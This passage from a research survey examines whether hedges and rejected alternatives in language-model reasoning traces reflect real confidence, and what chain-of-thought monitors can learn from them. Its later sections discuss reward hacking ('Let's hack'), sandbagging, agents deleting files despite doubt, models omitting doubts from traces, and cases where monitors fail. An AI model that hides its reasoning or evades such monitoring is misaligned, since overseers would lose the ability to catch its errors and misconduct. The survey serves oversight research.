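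**Negation** can reverse a word's meaning, so "it is not possible" is a firm claim and "I'm not certain" expresses doubt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ignore a match if "not", "no", "never" or a similar word appears among the three words before it. This rule correctly stops "not clearly" from counting as confident, but it would also discard the hedge in "not 80 but maybe 75". *SELFDOUBT* has no separate rule for negation, though its dictionaries can include whole phrases such as "not sure".

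**Words with two senses** are harder to handle with rules. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, then checked 200 random uses in models' explanations of moral judgements. None was a hedge, and about two-thirds were plain assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They left these words out, along with "would" and "should", which usually concerned hypothetical cases or obligations. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a similar problem with words that strengthen a claim, since "so", "right" and "well" have many other uses.

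The right list of hedges also depends on the subject. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), the most common hedge was "or", presumably because radiologists often name two possible explanations for what they see. But in algebra, "or" can be part of a complete and certain answer, such as "x = 2 or x = −2".

**Quoted text** can add hedges that aren't the model's own. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva left quotations in because they were rare in the short explanations they studied, but reasoning traces often repeat the question. If a question asks for the "most likely" cause of a symptom, a model that repeats it writes "likely", one of the *SELFDOUBT* seeds, before it starts reasoning. *SELFDOUBT* describes no step for removing repeated text.

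A plain count also gives every hedge the same weight. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that people use and interpret "possible" for probabilities from 17 to 89 per cent. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) accounts for this spread by giving each expression a range of confidence instead of a single value. A language model writes 20 sentences with each expression, other models rate how confident the sentences sound, and a probability distribution summarises up to 180 ratings. "Almost certainly" and "my random guess" therefore no longer count the same. However, the ratings come from language models and describe how confident a sentence sounds, not how often such claims are right.

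### Word lists or language models?

A language model can use context that a word list ignores. In the radiology study, Gemini received a sentence and one medical finding, and extracted only the words expressing uncertainty about that finding. Salimi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash quote each hedge, explain what it expressed, and leave out phrases such as "high risk", which describe the world rather than the writer's doubt. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to extract only hedges that would fit a sentence on any topic.

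Keyword matching and language model classifiers both make mistakes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* compared keyword matching with GPT-4o-mini for detecting self-reflection. Keyword matching missed reflection expressed in other words and sometimes flagged text that contained none. GPT-4o-mini fixed many of these errors but misclassified some responses, particularly when they were long and complex, as reasoning traces often are.

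Human labels also contain mistakes. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes a small language model trained to find hedges in spoken stories. The model scored 0.908 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed hedges and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score rose to 0.925 after the researchers corrected mistakes in the human labels, so some of the model's apparent errors were the annotators' mistakes.

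Counting verification phrases may be even less reliable than counting hedges. *ReflCtrl* compared keywords with a language-model judge on 1,000 traces and found that the keywords flagged the same stretch of reflection several times. *SELFDOUBT* could similarly count a single check that uses "check", "verify" and "recheck" as three, which would lower the ratio and make the answer look safer.

A check may also be superficial. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash examine 9,819 traces in which three models judged moral dilemmas. It found some form of checking in 85.6 per cent of the traces, but only 28.4 per cent contained a strong check, meaning one that could plausibly have changed the verdict. QwQ-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked their reasoning about equally often, in 86.0 and 85.1 per cent of traces, but strong checks appeared in 14.0 per cent of QwQ-32B's traces and 50.0 per cent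 of Claude's. Gemini agreed with human annotators on the strength of a check 79 per cent of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between the models is large. The hedge-to-verify ratio counts strong and superficial checks as equally good reasons to trust the answer.

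## Do a model's hedges match its internal confidence?

Wrong answers tend to follow traces with more hedges, but a model could produce that pattern without any internal measure of its uncertainty. In training text, people write "perhaps" about the causes of the First World War and not about 7 × 8. A model that picked up this habit would hedge more on hard topics, where it also makes more mistakes. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues similarly that, for stated confidence, a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do".

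The difference matters most when how hard a question looks doesn't match what the model knows. If the model's hedges follow the topic, it will hedge about an obscure date it knows well and sound sure about an easy-looking question it has misunderstood. A monitor looking for hedges would then miss the misunderstanding.

### Measuring wording against confidence

In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) split traces into steps and gave each step two scores from 0 to 1, one for how confident the wording sounds and one for the model's internal confidence.

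The first score, *decisiveness*, measures how assertive the step is. Gemini 2.5 Flash assigns it, guided by scored examples such as "Joris Delle was probably born in Épinal, France" (0.689). On short sentences, its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.88.

For internal confidence, they used three measures:

- *DeepConf* takes the five most probable candidates for each token and averages their surprisal. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the other four are very unlikely, so the average is high. The researchers divide it by 8 and cap the result at 1.
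- *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (RCC) starts from the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote and uses hidden states to select those most closely linked to the previous step. Each step's score is 40 per cent new and 60 per cent carried over from earlier steps.
- *Sampling consistency* restarts the model ten times just before a step and counts how many of the continuations agree with the original.

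The faithfulness of a step is then

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

so a step with a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.6. Two reasoning models, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, averaged between 0.65 and 0.79 on five sets of questions, depending on the set and the measure.

Those averages make the match look closer than it is. If a model's confidence always lay between 0.65 and 0.85, and every step had a decisiveness of 0.75, the model would score at least 0.90 even though its decisiveness never changed. Correlations are a better test of whether wording and confidence move together. Across steps, decisiveness had an average rank correlation of 0.45 with DeepConf, 0.21 with RCC and only 0.16 with sampling consistency. Even the 0.45 may partly reflect the kind of text, since a step like "80 × 1.25 = 100" is both assertive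 and easy to predict, while many different words can follow "maybe".

Decisiveness also depended on the type of task, but it was not always a reliable guide to accuracy. QwQ-32B was about equally decisive on Humanity's Last Exam (0.55) and on a set of multi-step reasoning stories (0.54), although it got 11 per cent of the exam questions right and 65 per cent of the stories.

### Learning to sound hesitant

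The clearest evidence that models can acquire hedges as a style comes from Gani and colleagues, who compared ordinary versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions tuned on SYNTHETIC-1, a collection of two million mathematics and science traces written by DeepSeek-R1. They tested all four models on AIME and on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Each cell shows the ordinary version's score, then the tuned version's.

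| Model and questions | Decisiveness | RCC | DeepConf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AIME | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.88 → 0.88 | 0.78 → 0.84 |
| Llama, SuperGPQA | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
| Qwen, AIME | 0.97 → 0.75 | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.96 → 0.87 |
| Qwen, SuperGPQA | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

The tuned models wrote traces seven to eleven times as long, with more hesitation, self-questioning and correction. Their decisiveness fell sharply. Their internal confidence mostly stayed high, although Qwen's DeepConf score dropped by about 0.09. Gani and colleagues conclude that the tuning made the models sound more cautious without lowering their internal confidence.

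That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on what "internal confidence" means. RCC and DeepConf start from token probabilities, so they mostly measure how predictable a model's next words are. A model can give the word "maybe" a very high probability even when its answer is highly uncertain. Sampling consistency would be a better guide to confidence in the answer, but the published comparison leaves it out.

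The size of the gap is also partly arbitrary because the two scores are on different scales. Under DeepConf, a model that gives one word a probability of 96 per cent and four others 1 per cent each scores only 0.46. If the researchers had divided the DeepConf score by 10 instead of 8, the tuned Llama's 0.79 on SuperGPQA would be about 0.63, much closer to its decisiveness of 0.46. The fall in decisiveness doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the more reliable result.

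A match between wording and internal confidence is not always desirable. On SuperGPQA, the ordinary Qwen model's wording and internal confidence were both high, giving it a faithfulness score of 0.88. Gani and colleagues don't report its accuracy, but the two larger reasoning models got only 40 and 47 per cent of these questions right. If Qwen did no better, the tuned version's hesitant wording gave readers a more appropriate warning, even though it was less faithful to the model's internal confidence.

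Tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces can also have the opposite effect. Qwen3-8B, which already reasons at length, combined very high DeepConf scores with hesitant wording. A version of the same base model tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces sounded more decisive and was less confident internally, so its faithfulness score on Humanity's Last Exam was higher, at 0.79 compared with 0.55. It also sounded more decisive than DeepSeek-R1. How hesitant a model sounds therefore depends on its whole training history, and a monitor can't assume that two models with the same base or the same teacher hedge alike.

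Asking models to be honest and telling them that they had good access to their own uncertainty barely changed the average faithfulness score, although this approach had worked on models without reasoning traces.

### Do hedges have a stable meaning for each model?

Gani and colleagues judged hedges by how people read them. But a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still use it consistently, in which case a monitor could learn how much confidence the word signals in that model. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested 13 models for this consistency, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions.

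The study asked models for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate confidence in a sentence, the researchers sampled more answers to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. For each hedge, they averaged the confidence of all the sentences containing it. For example, if a model wrote "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, "I think" would have a value of 0.7 for that model on those questions.

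These values were fairly stable on new questions from the same set. The average difference between a hedge's value and the model's confidence in a sentence containing it was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. On a different set of questions, the difference rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. Larger models in the same family usually had smaller differences. For Qwen3, the difference on a different set fell from 0.26 for the smallest model to 0.13 for the largest.

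Different hedges also had similar values. The researchers measured the spread as the standard deviation of the values divided by their average, and found it was between 0.08 and 0.29. Five hedges spaced evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 would give 0.57. The models therefore used only a small part of the scale, although their confidence in individual sentences ranged from 0 to 1.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order across question sets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When the researchers removed "no hedge", which they had counted as one of the expressions, the average rank correlation between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it didn't fall for every model. A monitor can thus learn more from whether a model hedges than from whether it writes "possibly" or "probably".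 The same was true of traces in *SELFDOUBT*.

The value of a hedge also varied with question difficulty. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a hedge's value and the model's accuracy across question sets was above 0.6. "Perhaps" tended to go with higher confidence on easy sets than on hard ones, much as people take "likely" to mean a higher probability when the event is common. A hedge is therefore hard to convert into a number without knowing the task.

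These results come from answers where researchers asked for hedges. In a reasoning trace, a model hedges without being asked and can resolve its doubt a few lines later, so its hedges may be more or less consistent than the requested ones.

### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that writing a trace helps a model say how likely it is to be right. They compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons.

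A reasoning model counted as better only if it beat the ordinary version on all three measures. One of these, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had an error of 0.042, against 0.129 for the ordinary version. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 73 and 72 per cent, so better answers can't explain the difference. The total of 33 may be slightly off, since the published figures for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical on all six sets, probably because of a copying error.

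Yoon and colleagues also cut traces off at successive points and asked the model for an answer and how confident it was. Calibration generally improved as the trace went on in reasoning models. In non-reasoning models, it mostly showed no clear trend and sometimes got worse.

Two other studies reported that longer reasoning makes models overconfident. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning. Gemini overestimated confidence in statements from climate reports by 6 per cent with no reasoning and by 21 per cent when allowed 384 tokens.

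### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears on a closer look at what each study measured.

| Study | What varied | Whose confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning or ordinary model | The model's, in its own answer | Better calibration |
| Mei and colleagues | Reasoning effort | The model's, in its own answer | Better on average, worse on some questions |
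| Lacombe and colleagues | Reasoning budget | Experts', in a scientific statement | Estimates too high |

Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether the scientists had labelled their confidence low, medium, high or very high. They didn't ask Gemini how sure it was of its own answers. A model that guesses "high" when the scientists wrote "medium" has misjudged their confidence, but it may have been quite unsure of its guess. Gemini's accuracy rose from 45 to 88 per cent when it could search the web, so it mainly lacked information. The study shows that extra reasoning can make a model overestimate the strength of scientific evidence, which is a separate problem from whether its hedges match its internal confidence.

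Mei and colleagues' results are better than their abstract suggests. On average, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. Calibration got worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions where extra reasoning barely improved accuracy, and on questions the models got wrong at every level of effort. On those questions, o3-mini's calibration error rose by 7 percentage points and Claude's by 2.

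Looking only at questions that a model always gets wrong makes deeper reasoning look worse, because it leaves out the mistakes that reasoning corrected. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right with little reasoning and states 80 per cent confidence each time. With more reasoning, it gets another 20 right and states 90 per cent each time. Its overall overconfidence (stated confidence minus accuracy) falls from 30 points to 20. On the 30 questions it still gets wrong, however, its overconfidence rises from 80 points to 90, which matters to anyone relying on confidence to catch the remaining errors.

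Calibration can also improve simply because a model's answers do. A model that always states 90 per cent confidence becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 90 per cent, even if it has learned nothing about its own limits. Mei and colleagues found that calibration error fell almost in step with rising accuracy in three of their four models, as it would if confidence were nearly constant. The TriviaQA result is stronger evidence that reasoning improves calibration because accuracy was nearly equal in that comparison.

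Yoon and colleagues also added "Wait" to the end of the trace to make reasoning models continue, but this didn't reliably improve calibration. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Mei and colleagues. Learning to reason at length seems to improve the calibration of stated confidence, but making a reasoning model continue for longer helps much less, especially when it lacks the relevant fact.

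Later results mostly agree. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence correlated with the chance of being right at an average of 0.94 in five reasoning models and 0.48 in other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, because a model that is always 20 points too confident can still have a perfect correlation. The study also found that overconfidence grew as one of its tasks became harder. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that longer reasoning made models less overconfident on tasks with several valid solutions.

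*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues for the opposite conclusion using 47 trick questions, but its evidence is weak. In the one small model tested at several reasoning lengths, calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning. The paper also reports that the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. These results can't both be right for the same answers, because calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

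### What happens when the hedges are removed?

Stated confidence differs from hedging, but one experiment by Yoon and colleagues connects the two. They had GPT-4.1 remove phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from the traces of the Qwen model above, changing as little else as possible. The Qwen model then read the edited trace and stated its confidence. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 removed the alternatives and backtracking.

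| TriviaQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trace | 73% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Hedges removed | 73% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Alternatives and backtracking removed | 73% | 0.161 | 0.73 |

With the hedges removed, the model became overconfident and nearly always stated a confidence of either 95 or 65 per cent. So hedges do affect the confidence a model states. But its stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, which suggests that most of the information about likely errors was elsewhere in the trace. Removing the alternatives left both calibration and this separation worse than removing the hedges did.

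GPT-4.1 may have contributed to the higher AUROC by using its own knowledge to soften false claims or strengthen true ones. The researchers checked 100 rewritten traces by hand, and more than 90 met their criteria, but checking the wording might not catch such subtle changes. The result still suggests that a monitor should give more weight to which alternatives a model considered than to how often it wrote "maybe".

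### Evidence of uncertainty or imitation?

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for treating expressions of doubt as evidence. The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its hidden states, on DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot. If these expressions were only performance, they should have been just as common in responses where the model's internal confidence was high from the start.

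But Boppana and colleagues got inconsistent results on whether the expressions and the shifts occurred at the same point in the trace. Without consistent evidence that they coincide, difficulty could explain the link, since a hard question might cause both internal shifts and a lot of hesitant wording. Their results on easy general-knowledge questions also support the sceptics, because the probe could often identify the final answer near the start, while the model went on writing as if it were still deciding.

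Xu (2026), in *Can You Trust What I Think?*, looked at individual claims instead of whole answers. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 wrote short biographies, and a language model labelled each claim in their reasoning traces as speculative, low-certainty or high-certainty. Claims with more certain wording were more often correct, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters. The study is preliminary and has no published figures. It also measures whether claims are correct, not the models' internal confidence, and the models may simply have hedged more about types of fact that are usually hard to recall.

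Part of the case for imitation is that models keep hedging after their answers are fixed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* located the sentence after which a model's answer stayed the same. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace, and a small GPT-OSS model after 43 to 68 per cent. The text after this point still contained plenty of hedging. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in that text, the GPT-OSS model kept its answer 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent when they altered the text before it.

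But a check may be real even when it doesn't change the answer. When the researchers altered half of the later numbers, the answer changed in 28 per cent of cases, so the model was still using that text. In many traces, the model also held other answers with high confidence and then dropped them before settling on one, so doubt at that stage looks genuine.

A mismatch could also arise if separate parts of a network handle knowledge and the expression of confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the parts that produce stated confidence are concentrated in middle and late layers, while the parts that retrieve facts extend over a longer path through earlier layers. Adjusting just ten components substantially improved calibration. Nobody has shown that hedges come from similarly separate components, but if they do, a model could have the information that it is unsure and fail to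 express it.

The two views can both be true. DeepSeek-R1 may hedge when it is unsure, and a smaller model trained on its traces may learn to hedge on the questions where DeepSeek-R1 was unsure. The smaller model's hedges would then be imitation, even though DeepSeek-R1's were evidence of its uncertainty.

### An experiment that would separate them

To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change which facts a model has learned while keeping the question and the writing style the same. They could invent 200 facts about fictional people and train two copies of one reasoning model, each on a different half of the facts, written in the same plain style. Both copies would then answer a question about each fact. Only one copy would have learned each answer, which the researchers could confirm by checking whether each copy's repeated answers agree.

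If hedges reflect a model's own uncertainty, each copy should hedge more on the facts it never learned. If they only follow the topic or a learned style, the two copies should hedge equally on the same question. Suppose the hedging rate is 30 per cent for unlearned facts and 10 per cent for learned ones. Question difficulty couldn't explain that difference, because both groups contain the same 200 questions.

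A third copy could learn the same facts as the first and then train on hesitant traces about unrelated subjects. If its hedging rates rose to 50 and 30 per cent, the hesitant style would have made the model hedge more without removing the signal, and a monitor could still compare the model's hedging with its usual rate. If both rates rose to 50 per cent, the training would have removed the signal.

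In the closest existing experiment, Kou and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors into the openings of solutions, and "wait" became much more common. The experiment kept the question fixed, but it counted "wait" rather than hedges, and it changed the text given to the model rather than the model's knowledge. Tests that change the text and tests that change the knowledge are both needed, because a model might reliably hedge about a fact it has never learned and still fail to detect a faulty step in its own reasoning.

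## What can a monitor learn from expressed doubt and rejected alternatives?

Besides counting the hedges in a trace, a monitor can identify what the model expressed doubt about, which alternatives it named, and what it did next.

### Doubt about an answer and doubt about an action

A model's reasoning can express doubt about its answer ("maybe it is 12") or about whether it should act ("am I allowed to do this?"). A monitor needs these two kinds of doubt for different oversight tasks.

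| | Doubt about an answer | Doubt about an action |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Maybe it is 12." | "Am I allowed to delete these files?" |
| Oversight task | Finding errors | Finding misconduct |
| Rejected alternative | Another possible answer | Another possible course of action |
| What the monitor should check | Whether the model resolved the doubt | Whether the model went ahead anyway |

Suppose a coding agent asks itself whether it may delete some files. That doubt is a sign of caution if the agent then checks with the user, but evidence that it had recognised a possible problem if it deletes the files anyway. A hedge count would not distinguish the two traces. It would also miss a model that expresses no doubt about cheating, as in "Let's hack", an example Korbak and colleagues quote.

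Most research on hedges in traces concerns doubt about answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) defends studying errors as a substitute for misconduct, on the grounds that deployed models rarely misbehave on demand and planted flaws may not resemble real ones. To detect either errors or misconduct, a monitor has to recognise a bad argument even when the conclusion looks acceptable. But errors are a weaker substitute when the signal is expressed doubt, because a model that breaks rules may have learned to leave its doubts out of the trace, while a model that makes an honest mistake in physics has no reason to do so.

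### Can a reader recover a model's confidence from its trace?

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested whether a model has to write out some reasoning before it can report how sure it is. They gave 270 questions to DeepSeek R1-32B, a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. To control the length of its reasoning, they cut the trace off at a set number of tokens and added "Wait," if the model tried to stop earlier. The model then gave an answer and a percentage for its confidence.

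| Questions | Reasoning | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | About 200 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Mathematics | None | 27% | 0.59 |
| Mathematics | About 200 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |

Accuracy on the factual questions hardly changed, so better answers can't explain why stated confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Across all the questions, the AUROC rose from 0.56 without reasoning to 0.80 with up to 500 tokens of reasoning. Average confidence stayed at about 95 per cent for right answers and fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones.

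Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden measure of confidence and has to explore its possible answers in writing. Their data suggest a weaker conclusion, because semantic entropy calculated from ten short answers without any reasoning had an AUROC of 0.88. The model's answers therefore reflected its uncertainty before it wrote a trace, even though it couldn't express that uncertainty as a useful number.

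They then gave the traces to a separate reader, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in each trace and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. They used the entropy of that prediction as the reader's uncertainty. In their example, a prediction of 90 per cent for Cambridge and 10 per cent for London has an entropy of 0.47 bits. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.841, almost the same as the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

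The two scores were about equally good at finding errors, but they often ranked answers differently. Their rank correlation was 0.57, so one ranking accounted for only about a third of the variation in the other. This overlap is too small to support the claim that the trace contains almost the entire confidence signal. When Podolak and Verma published the paper at a workshop in November 2025, the abstract no longer mentioned the reader.

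The experiment still suggests that much of the information comes from the named alternatives, because the reader's score is a spread of probability over them. A trace that goes back and forth between Cambridge and London gives the reader more answers to spread probability over than one that considers only Cambridge, even if the model never writes "maybe". This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that removing alternatives from a trace did more damage than removing hedges.

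However, Podolak and Verma didn't separate the effect of alternatives from that of hedges. They told DeepSeek to reason about its confidence and keep re-evaluating it, and one trace includes the words "My confidence is high because". The reader could have relied on such statements. It may also have used its own knowledge, since it was told to add the correct answer to the list of candidates. The reader improved as it saw more of the trace, so the trace helped, but the experiment can't show which words helped.

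### OpenAI's three kinds of test

Podolak and Verma's reader looked only for doubt about answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the OpenAI paper from December 2025, also covers misconduct. Its 13 evaluations are of three kinds, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises:

- **Intervention tests** change something about the task, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to tell from the trace whether the change affected the model's behaviour.
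- **Process tests** use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something measurable about the output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The main score is the one from the first section, which multiplies the monitor's *sensitivity* (real cases caught) by its *specificity* (innocent cases cleared). Its name, *g-mean-squared*, comes from the geometric mean of the two rates. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) writes it as:

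g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 250 runs. A monitor that catches 35 of the 50 and clears 190 of the other 200 scores 0.70 × 0.95, or about 0.67. A monitor that never flags anything would classify 80 per cent of the runs correctly but score zero.

Intervention tests need an adjustment, because a model may choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The hint has raised the rate from 20 to 80 per cent, a *total effect* of 60 points. At least 60/80, or three quarters, of the hinted answers are therefore due to the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) divides the monitor's detection rate by this fraction:

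adjusted sensitivity = min(share of hinted answers flagged / share due to the hint, 1)

If the monitor attributes 12 of the 24 answers to the hint, its adjusted sensitivity is 0.50/0.75, or 0.67. If it also leaves 90 per cent of negative cases unflagged, multiplying the two rates gives 0.60. OpenAI's intervention score uses the same fraction.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that a monitor should flag an answer if the model would not have given it without the hint, but nobody can observe the same run with and without the hint. A hint that affects the reasoning but not the answer doesn't count as a case to detect, and that would include a hint the model considers and rejects. Tests based on this definition can therefore reveal little about whether a monitor understands rejected alternatives, except when it wrongly flags one.

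### Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor

OpenAI found that monitorability generally improved as models reasoned longer. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final output. But monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether a model is telling users what they want to hear.

Developers who want a model that is easier to monitor can choose a smaller one and have it reason for longer. It can nearly match the performance of a larger model that reasons briefly. OpenAI calls the extra cost of running the smaller model this way a *monitorability tax*. OpenAI trained each model in this comparison only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

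Monitors also did better when they could read the model's response to a follow-up question such as "Did you do something sketchy?", especially if the original reasoning was short. The improvement was smaller when monitors saw only the answer and not the model's reasoning before it, so the reasoning evidently revealed more than the answer did.

A longer trace has more room for rejected options, plans and mentions of a hint, which probably explains part of the result. But OpenAI didn't measure which words helped the monitor, so the result isn't evidence that hedges in particular helped. Asking a model to reason for longer also differs from training it to reason briefly, because the training could change what the model leaves out.

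### Results from newer models

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (April 2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues published results for GPT-5.4 and fixed a flaw in the intervention score. Even if a hint has no effect, the hinted answer will be more common by chance in about half of the problems. The original method kept all of those problems, so a monitor could lose points for failing to detect an influence that didn't exist.

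The new method uses 60 per cent of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the other 40 per cent to calculate the score. On a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a reinforcement-learning run, but with the new method, too few problems showed a real effect after about 600 steps to report a score. The apparent fall came from noise and didn't mean the model had begun to hide its sandbagging.

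*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of OpenAI's evaluations on 12 models. It compared how monitorable the models were with how well they followed instructions about their traces, such as adding something, changing the style or leaving something out. The relationship varied with the instruction and the evaluation, so models with more control over their traces were not consistently harder to monitor.

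*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found cases in Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models where monitoring failed even though the model needed its trace to reach the answer. This limits the necessity argument by Korbak and colleagues, because a model that has to write down an intermediate result may not have to mention everything that influenced it.

### What if the hedges change and the facts don't?

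No published experiment appears to have removed hedges from reasoning traces and then measured how well an automated monitor detects errors or misconduct. The closest automated test, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), used final answers instead of reasoning traces. It added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to both right and wrong answers and asked language models to grade them against a reference answer.

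| Judge | Wrong answers caught | Right answers cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain answers | 47% | 95% | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 8B, hedged answers | 87% | 48% | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 70B, plain answers | 68% | 95% | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 70B, hedged answers | 76% | 92% | 0.70 |

The hedges made the smaller judge much stricter but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It caught far more errors but also rejected about half of the correct answers, even though it was given the reference answer. The larger judge changed much less. Both models are old, and current monitors may be less affected by hedges. However, *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), a newer study of an automated fact-checker, found that hedged rewrites shifted the checker's confidence significantly, while more assertive rewrites had a weaker effect.

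*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) inserted statements of uncertainty into reasoning traces, but measured the effect on the models writing the traces rather than on a monitor. After the insertions, four open models tended to turn away from mistaken reasoning. The models seldom noticed their errors unaided, and solved fewer than 40 per cent of the problems even when told where the error was. A separate monitor could therefore help decide where to insert a doubt.

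Seeing more of a trace can also make a judge worse. Xu found that models checked individual biographical claims less reliably when given the full trace than when given only the claim. A small classifier trained for the task did best when given the claim and only the matching sentences from the trace. This suggests that a monitor should look at the doubt expressed about a particular claim rather than the tone of the whole trace.

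A direct test would start with right and wrong attempts by one model at the same questions, with no instruction to discuss confidence. A monitor would estimate the chance of an error from each of four versions of every trace:

1. the original
2. the trace without hedges
3. the trace without rejected alternatives
4. the trace with the same amount of other text removed at random.

If removing hedges lowered the AUROC within questions from 0.75 to 0.74, and removing rejected alternatives lowered it to 0.62, most of the signal would come from the alternatives. The random deletions would show how much of the loss came from having less text. Whoever edits the traces shouldn't know the right answers, because their edits might unintentionally reveal them.

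The two kinds of wording are hard to separate completely. Removing "maybe" from "maybe it's London" turns an alternative into a firm claim. Replacing the phrase with a neutral label such as "Candidate: London" would avoid this. To test whether doubt about actions helps a monitor, researchers could remove sentences such as "am I allowed to do this?" from traces of models that did and didn't break a rule, and compare the monitor's g-mean² before and after.

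### How do people react to hedges and fluent mistakes?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI-written explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. They made the wording hedged, neutral or confident, and some explanations had a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step. People reported an error in 50.4 per cent of hedged explanations, 47.0 per cent of neutral ones and 40.5 per cent of confident ones. Only the drop for confident wording was clearly larger than chance. The wording barely affected how much people agreed with the judgement or trusted the system.

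These percentages seem to include explanations without errors, since they would be higher if they covered only flawed ones. On average, people reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed explanations and 15.5 per cent of the sound ones. Confident wording may therefore have made people less suspicious in general, not only worse at catching mistakes.

The type of error mattered more than the tone. People noticed 69 per cent of contradictions but only 39 per cent of missing steps. An AI judge caught 31 per cent of the missing steps when given a general question about errors and 79 per cent when the prompt defined the types of error, with no increase in false alarms. The missing steps were premises and inferences, not rejected alternatives. Omitted alternatives may be just as easy to overlook, because a reader who doesn't know that a model considered London has little reason to ask why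 it isn't in the trace.

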